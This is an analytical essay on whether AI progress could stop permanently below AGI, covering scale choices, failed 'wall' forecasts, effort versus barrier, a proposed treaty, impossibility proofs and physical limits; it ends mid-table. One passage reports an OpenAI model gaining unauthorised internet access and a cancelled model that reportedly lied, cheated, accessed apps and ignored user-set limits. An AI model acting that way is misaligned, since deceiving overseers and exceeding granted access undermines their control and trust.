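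If progress is measured in minutes, which may seem natural because employers pay for work by the hour, the seven hours between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which adds up to less than five hours. People's own times suggest a different scale. A problem that takes a mathematician an hour might take a beginner months, and few would say the mathematician is hundreds of times as intelligent. Indexes that combine many tests have the same problem. Epoch AI, for example, builds its mathematics index by assuming a particular curve between a model's ability and its chance of answering a question, and the choice of curve affects how far apart the models' scores are.

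Some claims about progress stay true under any change of scale f that preserves order, meaning that a higher level always gets a higher number. The level c(t) is constant after some date if and only if f(c(t)) is, so a halt on one such scale is a halt on all of them. Similarly, c(t) < A if and only if f(c(t)) < f(A), so a ceiling below AGI remains one as long as the threshold A is rescaled too. But whether progress is "exponential", "accelerating", "slowing" or "halfway to AGI" depends on the scale.

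The inflection point of a progress curve also depends on the scale. A logistic curve has no inflection point on a logarithmic scale, because its growth slows from the start. Ge and colleagues found an inflection on 6 June 2025 in a curve measured in minutes, and a different scale could move or remove it. This makes it hard to infer a ceiling from an inflection point, even though a real ceiling would appear on every scale.

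Observers can recognise a pause in progress by checking whether any new system is better than the best old one, without measuring by how much. But they need to agree on how to rank the systems, and different tests can produce different rankings. For Opus 4.5, the 50 per cent line rose but the 80 per cent line barely moved, and no change of scale turns one into the other.

### Walls announced so far

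People have announced a limit several times, usually without fitting a curve. Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, and GPT-4 came out a year later. Marcus now says the essay was about pure scaling, which means improving AI only with larger models and more data. He credits many of the recent gains to additions such as code interpreters and software that checks a model's work, and sees this as support for his view that neural networks need such tools.

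In November 2024 several news outlets reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved less than the company hoped. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had plateaued. Yet METR's horizon for the leading models rose from 40 minutes in December 2024 to three hours the following August, mostly because of reasoning. The two-component model of Ge and colleagues puts the inflection of the base component on 21 November 2024, almost exactly when those reports appeared. If that is right, the reports were correct about pre-training and wrong only as a forecast of frontier capability. Epoch AI's results partly fit this. Models without reasoning improved more slowly, but they did so along a straight line that showed no sign of levelling off.

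GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, and commentators again asked whether AI had stopped improving. Six months later, METR's estimate for the leading model was four times its estimate for GPT-5. In early 2026 the claim of a plateau was made again, more carefully, using a fitted sigmoid, but that spring's models rose above the curve. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) concluded in its 2026 annual report that capability "is not plateauing".

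### The case for slowing in November 2026

The expert panel of another Stanford project, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), sounded less confident. AI100 convenes a panel every five years to assess the field, and it published its third report on 10 November. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel credits scaling with the biggest advances of the past five years, but finds that good new data are running out and that computing power for the leading models has become too expensive. It thinks further progress will come from better algorithms and from smaller models that reason for longer.

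This claim, too, is about a method. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's main conclusions, the last of which is that the next five years should surprise people as much as the past five did, if the present pace continues. The two Stanford reports are compatible, because capability can accelerate while its main source of growth runs low, as long as something else replaces that source.

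Some people who expect AGI soon also expect progress to slow first. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, calculated that time horizons were growing tenfold each year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward, accounts for a large share of spending on computing power. The post still treated the fast pace as a sign that AGI might be about three years away.

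Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, challenges METR's curve more directly. Naam compared horizons based on benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most capable models on 1 September, Naam's estimate from benchmarks was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

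Critics had expected such a gap. Witkin had already objected in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unlike real work, partly because software can score them automatically, they involve no other people or AI agents, and few of them punish mistakes. METR acknowledges these differences.

However, a constant gap between real and benchmark horizons would delay progress without slowing it. If real horizons were always 1/33 of the benchmark ones, they would double just as often and reach any given length about five doublings later. That is a delay of three years at seven months per doubling, or a year and a half at the tenfold yearly pace. Only Naam's other finding bears on whether progress is slowing: OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. That finding covers only four months at one company, and the horizon was still growing.

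Naam also lists three objections to the comparison. The benchmark figures are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured by METR, and that index, which combines many tests, may not be the ideal measure. Anthropic, which has released less data, may be far ahead of the other two companies. And some of the tasks that employees give to AI may be impossible, which could matter a great deal at 80 per cent success. If 15 per cent of tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall. If more than 20 per cent are impossible, no model can reach it.

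The available evidence on Anthropic instead suggests that progress is speeding up. METR studied the company's internal data and reported in November that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), Zvi stresses that the speed-up is clear only when unreleased models are included. From public models alone, one could still argue that capabilities jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise advanced at an unchanged pace. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in AI research and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. But Anthropic had METR remove some key findings from the public version, so outsiders can't check the part of the argument that matters most for a ceiling.

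Both sides could be right. The Anthropic estimate uses the Epoch index, which Naam doubts is a good guide to real work, and Naam's data come from other companies. A model can improve quickly on tests while employees find it only a little more useful than before. Neither set of figures shows a halt, and by the argument about scales, "twice as fast" and "much more slowly" have meaning only relative to the measure used.

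### Why only failures are on record

Every claim of a permanent wall in AI progress that anyone has been able to check has turned out to be wrong. This record is weaker evidence against the next claim than it seems, because a breakthrough can refute such a claim but nothing can confirm one.

Suppose people announce a permanent ceiling in 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026, and only the fourth announcement is right. In 2100, the record will contain three failed predictions and one that is still open. The record would be the same if the fourth prediction were going to fail in 2101. Even if the ceiling is real, critics could say forever that every settled prediction of one had been wrong.

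Oil forecasts are an example. Sandberg and colleagues describe how experts have repeatedly announced, since M. King Hubbert's predictions in 1956, that world oil production was about to peak, and production kept rising. But it has to peak at some point because the amount of oil in the ground is finite. The failed forecasts show that people are bad at predicting when production will peak, but they are no evidence that it never will.

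Past claims that AI had hit a wall are informative in the same limited way. AI kept improving through a disappointing model, a shortage of data and a sigmoid with its inflection in the recent past, so none of these reliably shows that progress is about to end. Few of these claims were about a permanent wall. Most were about a method or the near future, and Ge and colleagues explicitly allowed for new breakthroughs.

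If people who expect a wall gave a number and a date, their predictions could come true as well as fail. For example, they could have predicted that "No model will have a 50 per cent horizon above six hours before the end of 2026." METR's later estimates would have counted against that prediction. One with a higher number might have come true, but METR's present test couldn't have shown this if the number were above 16 hours.

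## Has AI stopped because it can go no further, or because people stopped trying?

Suppose frontier capability reaches 0.9A and stays there for fifty years. AI may have reached a limit that no amount of work would overcome, or people may have stopped trying to improve it. Both explanations fit the same record of capability, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

### Gold spheres and uranium spheres

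Philosophers often illustrate this difference with gold and uranium. No sphere of either metal is a mile wide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature*, this is an accident for gold but arguably a law for uranium. Uranium has a critical mass, above which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, so a sphere would explode long before it was a mile wide.

A complete list of all the spheres that ever exist would contain no mile-wide ones of gold or uranium. Someone who tried to make the gold sphere could have succeeded with enough gold, but the uranium would have exploded long before it reached that size. AI could likewise stay below AGI forever because of a barrier or because people stopped trying, and more effort would have led to AGI only if there was no barrier.

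Some philosophers think that even a complete history of the universe might not reveal its laws. The encyclopedia describes a universe in which a single object moves through empty space at one metre per second. It may be a law there that everything moves at this speed, or there may be nothing to push the object. Followers of David Hume deny that these are two possibilities, because they think laws are only patterns in what happens. For David Lewis, a law is a truth that belongs to the description of the world that best combines simplicity and information. The fact about uranium qualifies because it follows from quantum theory and the nature of uranium. On this view, a barrier to AGI could follow from a general theory of learning or computation even if nobody ever reached it.

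Neither example is as clear as it looks. A mile-wide gold sphere would weigh about 42 billion tonnes, nearly 200,000 times as much as all the gold ever mined, so people could not simply have chosen to make one. Natural uranium contains too little uranium-235 for a solid lump of any size to explode, so the "law" holds only for enriched uranium. Claims about AI can go wrong in the same ways. People may not have tried something because they could not afford to, and a barrier may block only one way of building AI.

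### Changing the effort

If the two explanations differ in what more effort would achieve, the obvious test is to see what happens when effort changes.

| | Capability rises | Capability stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| Effort rises | There was no barrier at the old level, though progress may be getting harder | The best evidence of a barrier, provided the effort went into the right things |
| Effort falls | There was no barrier at the old level, and progress is cheap or earlier work is paying off late | Little evidence either way, because both explanations predict it |

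The formula for a quiet period shows how much the two right-hand cells differ. Let the probability of a barrier at the present level be 20 per cent. Suppose that, without a barrier, breakthroughs come at a hazard rate of 0.5 a year with today's effort, and that the rate rises and falls in proportion to effort. Five years without a breakthrough then have these effects:

| Effort during the five years | Probability of a barrier afterwards |
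|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| A tenth of today's | 24% |
| Half of today's | 47% |
| The same as today's | 75% |
| Twice today's | 97% |

If nobody works on AI, the probability of a barrier stays at 20 per cent even after a thousand years without progress. The proportional rule can give large efforts too much weight, since twice as many researchers may partly duplicate one another's work.

Effort also responds to results. Investors who meet a real barrier will eventually give up, so most old plateaus end up in the bottom right cell, whatever caused them. The order of events can help identify the cause. If spending grew for fifteen years without improving AI and then collapsed, a barrier is the likely cause. If spending collapsed while AI was still improving, people probably stopped for some other reason, although well-informed investors might have seen a barrier coming and left early.

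### How hard people are trying

Computing power, spending and the number of researchers each give a measure of AI companies' effort, but none is reliable on its own. Companies use many of their chips to serve customers instead of training new models. Spending can rise because chips have become more expensive. A count of researchers leaves out research done by AI.

Companies may also be working to make AI cheaper rather than more capable. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026, approached the scores of the company's best model at about a fifth of the price, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*. If every company spent ten years making existing abilities cheaper, effort could rise while frontier capability stayed flat, even if nothing prevented further progress.

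Economists have a way to separate a lack of effort from a lack of results. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, write growth as a product:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

The "effective" number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, so a rise in wages doesn't count as more research. Suppose AI improves by 10 per cent a year with 100 effective researchers, and twenty years later by only 2 per cent a year. If the number of effective researchers has fallen to 20, each achieves as much as before, and progress slowed because people did less research. If the number is still 100, productivity has fallen to a fifth of its old level. If it has risen to 400, productivity has fallen to a twentieth.

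When nobody does research, productivity is zero divided by zero, so the formula can't be used to distinguish a field with no ideas left from one with many ideas that nobody is pursuing.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell in every industry they examined. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a workforce the size of the one in the early 1970s would now need about 36 years for each doubling. A graph of chip density would then look almost flat, and many people would probably conclude that chips had reached a physical limit.

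So falling productivity means that progress depends on growing effort, not that there is a barrier. Effort can't grow forever. If growth in computing power slows around 2030, as some forecasters expect, AI progress could flatten for that reason.

How far productivity has fallen also depends on the units. Forty years of doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors by about a million. Measured in transistors added per researcher, productivity has risen more than 50,000-fold. General ability has no natural unit, so nobody can say in absolute terms how fast AI research is losing productivity. But a barrier would reduce productivity to zero, which is the same in any unit.

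### The airspeed record

By July 2026, the speed record for crewed jet aircraft had stood for fifty years. It is a useful comparison for AI because many people see it as an example of a technology that reached its limit.

| Date | Aircraft | Speed in km/h | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | 755 | Propeller |
| November 1945 | Gloster Meteor | 976 | Jet |
| May 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | 3,332 | Jet |
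| October 1967 | North American X-15 | 7,274 | Crewed rocket plane |
| July 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird | 3,530 | Jet, current record |
| November 2004 | NASA X-43A | 10,870 | Uncrewed, air-breathing |

The speed record for jets more than tripled in the twenty years to 1965, rose another 6 per cent by 1976, and has stood since. Astral Codex Ten attributes the halt both to the engines and to a lack of economic or regulatory reasons to go faster. Ramjets, which use the aircraft's own speed to compress the air, supposedly reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h.

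The claim about ramjets is wrong, and there is no barrier to air-breathing flight at 3,500 km/h. The Blackbird's turbojets worked partly like ramjets at high speed, and in the 1950s an uncrewed ramjet test vehicle, the Lockheed X-7, had already reached about 4,640 km/h. The X-43A later flew three times as fast as the Blackbird with a scramjet, a ramjet in which the air stays supersonic.

But the X-43A had no crew. Another aircraft carried it up, a rocket accelerated it, and its engine ran for about ten seconds. Nobody has solved the much harder problem of building a crewed aircraft that can take off from a runway, reach such speeds and land safely, and few have paid to try. The US Air Force retired the Blackbird in 1989 and, after a brief revival, again in 1998. Lockheed Martin proposed a hypersonic successor in 2013, but as of 2025 there had been no confirmed test flight.

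This puts the record in the bottom right cell, where it is hard to tell the cause of a plateau from the plateau itself. Almost all the evidence that the cause was money rather than engineering comes from the other aircraft in the table. If AI progress stopped, related technologies might provide similar clues, but none is related to general intelligence in quite the way a rocket plane is related to a jet.

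Even the top right cell can be misleading, as propeller aircraft show. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, and the fastest piston-engined aircraft of 2017 flew at 855 km/h, only 13 per cent faster than the Me 209 in 1939. A government that spent a fortune on faster propeller aircraft in the 1940s would have met a real barrier. But it would have been wrong to conclude that aircraft could go no faster, because the first jet had flown four months after the Me 209 set its record. Effort can reveal a barrier to the methods people are trying, but a barrier to AGI would have to block all other methods too.

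### Possible, but too expensive

Progress can also stop when it is still possible but costs more than anyone will pay, a common case that the choice between "can't" and "won't" leaves out. Suppose the next AI breakthrough costs $100 billion and each one after that costs twice as much as the last. The eleventh would cost about $100 trillion, close to what the world produces in a year. No law of nature forbids it, but people would stop somewhere in the series, and it would be hard to tell whether they couldn't afford the next breakthrough or chose not to pay for it.

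A limit of this kind depends on prices. If demand from other industries made chips a thousand times cheaper, people could afford about ten more breakthroughs. A halt caused by cost is therefore less likely to last than one caused by a barrier, unless the cost of each breakthrough rises faster than other prices fall.

AI progress can also halt because investors come to doubt that more is possible. Suppose they are initially 80 per cent sure that another breakthrough is possible, and that if one is, each year of full spending has a 20 per cent chance of achieving it. They will pay as long as they think a breakthrough is more likely to be possible than not. After six failed years they are 51 per cent sure and pay for another year. After the seventh failure they are 46 per cent sure and stop.

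If a breakthrough was possible all along, there was still a 21 per cent chance that seven attempts in a row would fail, leading investors to give up and progress to halt. Their reasoning would be sound, but once they stopped spending they would get no new evidence, and they could remain 46 per cent sure forever. To outsiders, the halt would seem to confirm their doubts.

Funders cut their support for AI in the 1970s and again around 1990, after results had fallen short of promises, and these periods became known as AI winters. Neither was permanent, because some researchers carried on with small budgets, and much cheaper computers later made their methods work. A loop of disappointing results and funding cuts could last forever only if it discouraged everyone, including people who can afford to try something unfashionable.

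### A ban would leave the question open

A deliberate stop is the clearest case of people not trying. The most detailed plan for one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would stop progress before AI reached the kind of AGI that can automate AI research, and keep it stopped until developers could build superintelligence safely, "potentially decades" later.

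The agreement would measure effort, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure intelligence. Its main unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetical operation:

| What the agreement covers | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| More computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in one place | Only in monitored facilities |
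| Research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Prohibited |

The prohibition on research is included because better algorithms can make a model more capable without more computing power. The coalition would also have to include nearly everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

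If the agreement worked for two hundred years, AI would stay below AGI for that time, but people would learn almost nothing about whether AGI was possible. Enforcing the ban would show only that governments took the possibility seriously, since they wouldn't need inspectors to prevent something they thought impossible, such as a perpetual motion machine. Governments can be wrong about what is possible.

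Some evidence could still come from small models. DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, took about four times as much computing power to train as the agreement would allow. People could keep using existing models, so frontier capability would stay flat even if new models of the permitted size were catching up with the old ones. That progress would show that research was still productive. But the agreement would restrict much of the research needed to find this out, so a lack of progress would prove little.

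A secret project that violated the halt could settle part of the question. If inspectors found that it had built a model better than any earlier one, they would know there had been no barrier at the old level. They would also have a good reason not to publish the finding.

### What the public record leaves out

Outsiders can be wrong about both effort and capability, as OpenAI's 2026 training pause shows. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, but that the company disclosed this only on 23 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the pause at 11 days. Anyone who relied on OpenAI's announcements would have thought the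 pause lasted 33 days.

OpenAI had also planned to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that it was expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. Digital Trends reports that in internal tests it was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, and OpenAI called off the release in late September.

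Its successor came out on 17 November. According to company figures reported by Riley (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work and GPT-6.2 Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, and 9 points more on a test of scientific work. These gains are relative to the previous public model, so they don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is more capable than the model OpenAI held back.

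In the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the public saw no improvement in OpenAI's flagship models. For at least 50 of those days, OpenAI had a model that did better on complex tasks. If frontier capability includes what a system has shown in private tests, OpenAI's frontier rose in September, and the public learned of this only because newspapers reported the cancellation.

Seventy-five days is trivial compared with "forever", but secrecy can hide progress for much longer. The official airspeed record stayed at 755 km/h from April 1939 to November 1945. In that time a German rocket plane secretly reached 1,004 km/h, and another version later reached 1,130 km/h in a dive. The first official record after the war, 976 km/h, was slower than either. Someone who followed only the official list would have seen no progress for six and a half years, while the fastest aircraft became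 50 per cent faster.

Releases can also make AI seem to be advancing when the frontier hasn't moved. GPT-6.1 Sol appeared the day after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It matched GPT-6 Astra on one programming test and came within 2.1 points of it on a test of computer use, at much lower cost. That was useful to customers, but it didn't raise the frontier on either test. Companies could launch a better product every month for years without their best systems becoming any more capable.

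OpenAI's safeguards restrict what GPT-6.2 Astra will do in cybersecurity, and Riley notes that they also block some legitimate research. Tests of the public version may therefore understate what the underlying model can do. To be confident of a halt, observers would need access to unreleased models and to company accounts, including those of projects that governments wanted to keep secret.

### When the cause matters

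Someone who asks only whether AI will stay below AGI may not care why, since the answer is the same whether physics, cost or a treaty prevents AGI.

To estimate the probability of a ceiling, however, a forecaster has to consider the causes separately. Let b be the probability that there is a barrier below AGI, and s the probability that, if there is none, people never make enough effort to get there. Then

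P(ceiling) = b + (1 − b)s

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 per cent probability that AI cannot reach AGI (b), and a 10 per cent probability that, if it can, development stops for good first (s). The forecaster should then put the probability of a ceiling, from either cause, at 28 per cent. Research results and theory are the main evidence about b, while s depends mostly on budgets, politics and how long civilisation lasts.

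A barrier is also more likely to last than a ban, because nobody has to maintain it, while a ban has to survive every change of government. If a worldwide ban has a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five centuries. At that rate, given unlimited time, it would certainly end.

The ban could still be permanent if everyone capable of building AI disappeared before it ended. If the yearly chance of that is 0.1 per cent, the chance that it happens before the ban ends is about 0.1/1.1, or 9 per cent. If AGI is sure to follow whenever the ban ends and there is no barrier, s is 9 per cent and the probability of a ceiling is 27 per cent. If the ban were ten times as durable, with a yearly chance of ending of 0.1 per cent, s would be 50 per cent and the probability of a ceiling would be 60 per cent, even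 though the forecaster's opinion about what AI can do would be the same.

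## Could a theorem or a law of physics settle it without waiting?

A proof might show that AGI will never come, which no number of years without AGI can do. Euclid proved more than two thousand years ago that there is no largest prime number, so nobody has to keep looking for one. A theorem that AI cannot reach the AGI threshold would likewise cover every future year, so people could be confident of a ceiling without waiting.

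### What a proof would have to show

To settle the question, a proof must apply to every possible AI system, including those nobody has thought of yet, and it must establish a limit below AGI. Many claims about the limits of AI meet only one of these conditions.

In Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun says that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (the large language models behind today's chatbots). If he is right, that method has a limit below AGI, but the limit applies only to that method. He expects other methods to go further and has founded a company to develop them.

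Alan Turing's 1936 proof has the opposite fault. It shows that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. This holds for all computers, present and future, but no person is known to have the ability either, so an AI could match everyone alive without it. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists many other theorems, including the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no learning method, in a brain or a computer, beats any other when averaged over all possible problems.

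Similar caution applies to intractable problems, for which the time needed to find a solution grows so fast with the problem's size that large cases can't be solved in practice. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) stresses that such problems are generally thought to be at least as hard for people as for computers. Factoring large numbers, for example, seems hard for both, though computers are much better at it.

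A proof from physics would be only as certain as the laws it assumes, and observation can't verify those laws any more than it can verify a ceiling. But physicists have tested the conservation of energy in many different ways, whereas the evidence for a ceiling would come from a single history of AI. Engineers can therefore dismiss a perpetual motion machine without waiting to see whether it stops. If someone proved that AGI would violate an equally well-tested law, we could be about as confident that there is a ceiling.

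### Learning from human behaviour

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) is the most ambitious recent attempt. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or bias, and the engineer can use any machine learning method, present or future. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thought is a form of computation, so in their scenario a suitable program must exist.

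Dr Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that satisfies

chance of human-like behaviour ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |B_s| is the number that would be human-like in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. This is a very weak requirement. If one behaviour in a hundred is human-like, random guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², a program that succeeds 1.01 per cent of the time would meet it. The engineer's method also doesn't have to find such a program every time.

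Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no efficient method can do this, because it would also solve a problem already known to be intractable. In that problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, each example pairs a string of bits with a single bit. Either some short, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to say which. If Dr Ingenia had an efficient method, someone could feed it these examples as if they were human behaviour and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat a coin toss, a perfect program would have to exist, and if repeated attempts all failed, there would almost certainly be none. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is supposed to be impossible.

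Even a flawless version of this proof would depend on the conjecture that P and NP differ, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is "NP-hard", which rules out an efficient solution only if that conjecture holds (strictly, a slightly stronger version that also covers randomised methods).

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a more serious problem. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Dr Ingenia, the examples follow the pattern of human behaviour, but in the proof they can follow any pattern from which a computer can efficiently generate examples. The proof therefore shows that every efficient method fails on some pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. To rule out human-like AI, it would have to show that every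 efficient method fails on human behaviour, and this doesn't follow, because different methods may fail on different patterns.

To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every step still holds, so the proof would also show that no efficient method can learn to label those photographs, yet neural networks learned to do so in 2012. The same reasoning would imply that a computer couldn't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

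The low bar also makes the conclusion hard to believe, because language models correctly guess the next word of a human text far more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues say that the likeness to people disappears under rigorous tests, and that today's systems don't match human behaviour even approximately. But tests showing that AI often differs from people are not enough to defend a theorem that rules out a success rate of 1.01 per cent.

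Anyone repairing the proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. They would also have to show that AI can't learn some part of human behaviour that AGI requires. If a person encrypts a message with a secret random key, for example, no AI could learn to predict the result without the key, but AGI doesn't require that ability.

The repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. Some neural networks have a structure that suits photographs, so they learn from photographs much more easily than a method without that bias. Another bias might suit human behaviour equally well. Guerzhoy grants that people may never discover it, but nobody has proved that they can't.

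Even a repaired theorem would cover only one route to AGI, imitating human behaviour from examples. Most definitions of AGI require an AI to be as capable as people, and it might achieve that without behaving like them. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player, often with moves that no person would choose.

Proving that a problem is intractable also doesn't prove that it will never be solved. The Dutch-language trade magazine Computable reported that there will never be enough computing power to create AGI by machine learning. The paper itself makes the weaker claim that human-like AI is astronomically unlikely "within the next few decades or so". If a task takes 2^n steps, a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second needs about one second when n is 60 and 40,000 years when n is 100. Van Rooij and colleagues expect situations of human-level complexity to be far out of reach,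 but their theorem doesn't specify how large n can be before the computation becomes infeasible.

### Gödel's theorem

An older argument starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic has a true statement, called its Gödel sentence, that the rules can't prove. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose applied this to machines. A computer that proves theorems follows formal rules, so there is a Gödel sentence it can't prove. They argued that a person who understands Gödel's argument can see that the sentence is true, so no computer can equal the human mind. If the argument worked, it would meet both conditions, because it covers every computer and puts the limit below human ability.

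The standard answer is that people know only that the Gödel sentence is true if the rules are consistent, and a computer can prove the same conditional. If a computer were as complicated as a human mind, nobody could simply see that its rules were consistent. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) notes in a summary of the debate that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound either. Gödel's theorem sets no limit for a machine that may make mistakes, as people do.

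Panigrahy and Sharan prove the more modest result that no AI can be "accurate", be "trusted" and have "human-level reasoning" all at once. An AI is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know", and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Their proof uses an AI that judges whether programs always stop, and a program, G, that it can't judge. G's input is another program and a record of the AI's reasoning about that program. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict "always stops", G runs the other program on the same input and then returns an output different from that program's. Otherwise G stops at once. If the AI is accurate, G always stops, because it runs only programs that always stop. But the AI can never give that verdict on G. If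 it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of the AI's reasoning, and G would have to return an output different from its own, which is impossible. People who trust the AI can follow this argument and conclude that G always stops, while the AI has to answer "don't know".

The result does not apply to an AI that is occasionally wrong, as every person is, so it does not limit AI in general. Its definition of human-level reasoning is also so strict that an AI can fall short of it by failing one specially built puzzle, and that failure would hardly affect the AI's score on a broad test of ability.

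### Complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, breaks their argument into steps, which come down to these:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
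3. This requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
4. No mathematical model can predict complex systems in this way.
5. Therefore AGI is impossible.

They call a system complex if, among other things, its behaviour depends on more than its last few steps and averages don't describe it adequately.

Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, points out that "can't" in step 4 could mean either that nobody knows a suitable method or that no such method can exist. The argument works only with the second meaning, but Landgrebe and Smith's evidence supports only the first. They give Turing's proof as an example of mathematical impossibility but offer no comparable proof of their own. They say that a suitable method would require a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg ruled out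 such an advance. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

Steps 2 and 3 are also doubtful. Human intelligence varies, and an AI only has to fall within that range, which doesn't require copying anyone's brain. Even a copy wouldn't have to predict what the original does. A weather simulation can't tell us whether it will rain in London in three months, but the simulated weather still behaves like weather. Rapaport adds that people also deal with a complex world using incomplete models, so it is unclear why an AI would need a perfect one.

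The comparison with perpetual motion fails because a perpetual motion machine would violate known laws of physics, and Landgrebe and Smith haven't named a law that AGI would violate.

### What physics does limit

Physics limits what any computer can do. In 1961, Rolf Landauer derived the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. Nvidia's H100 chip uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation, roughly 250 million times as much. Even if each operation erases a thousand bits, chips could become about 250,000 times as efficient before they reached this limit.

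No signal can travel faster than light, so the parts of a large computer have to wait for one another. But nerve signals are far slower, travelling at about 120 metres per second in the fastest fibres. At that speed a signal takes more than a millisecond to cross the brain, and light travels over 300 kilometres in that time.

Power and data are finite too, but the brain needs only about 20 watts, and people learn from remarkably little experience. Transformer compares the 50 supervised hours that a learner driver needs in Florida with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving system has covered, which amounts to hundreds of human lifetimes. A shortage of data could therefore stop one kind of learner and not another. (The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because people start with abilities that evolution has built into their brains.)

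The brain stays within all these limits, so none of them can prevent human-level intelligence.

### Six kinds of ceiling

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) distinguishes six kinds of ceiling at which progress might level off if AI took over the work of improving AI. The last two columns of this table show whether each one meets the two conditions for a proof, with the AGI threshold set at about the level of one capable person.

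| Ceiling on | Ord's reason or example | Does it apply to every AI? | Could it lie below AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
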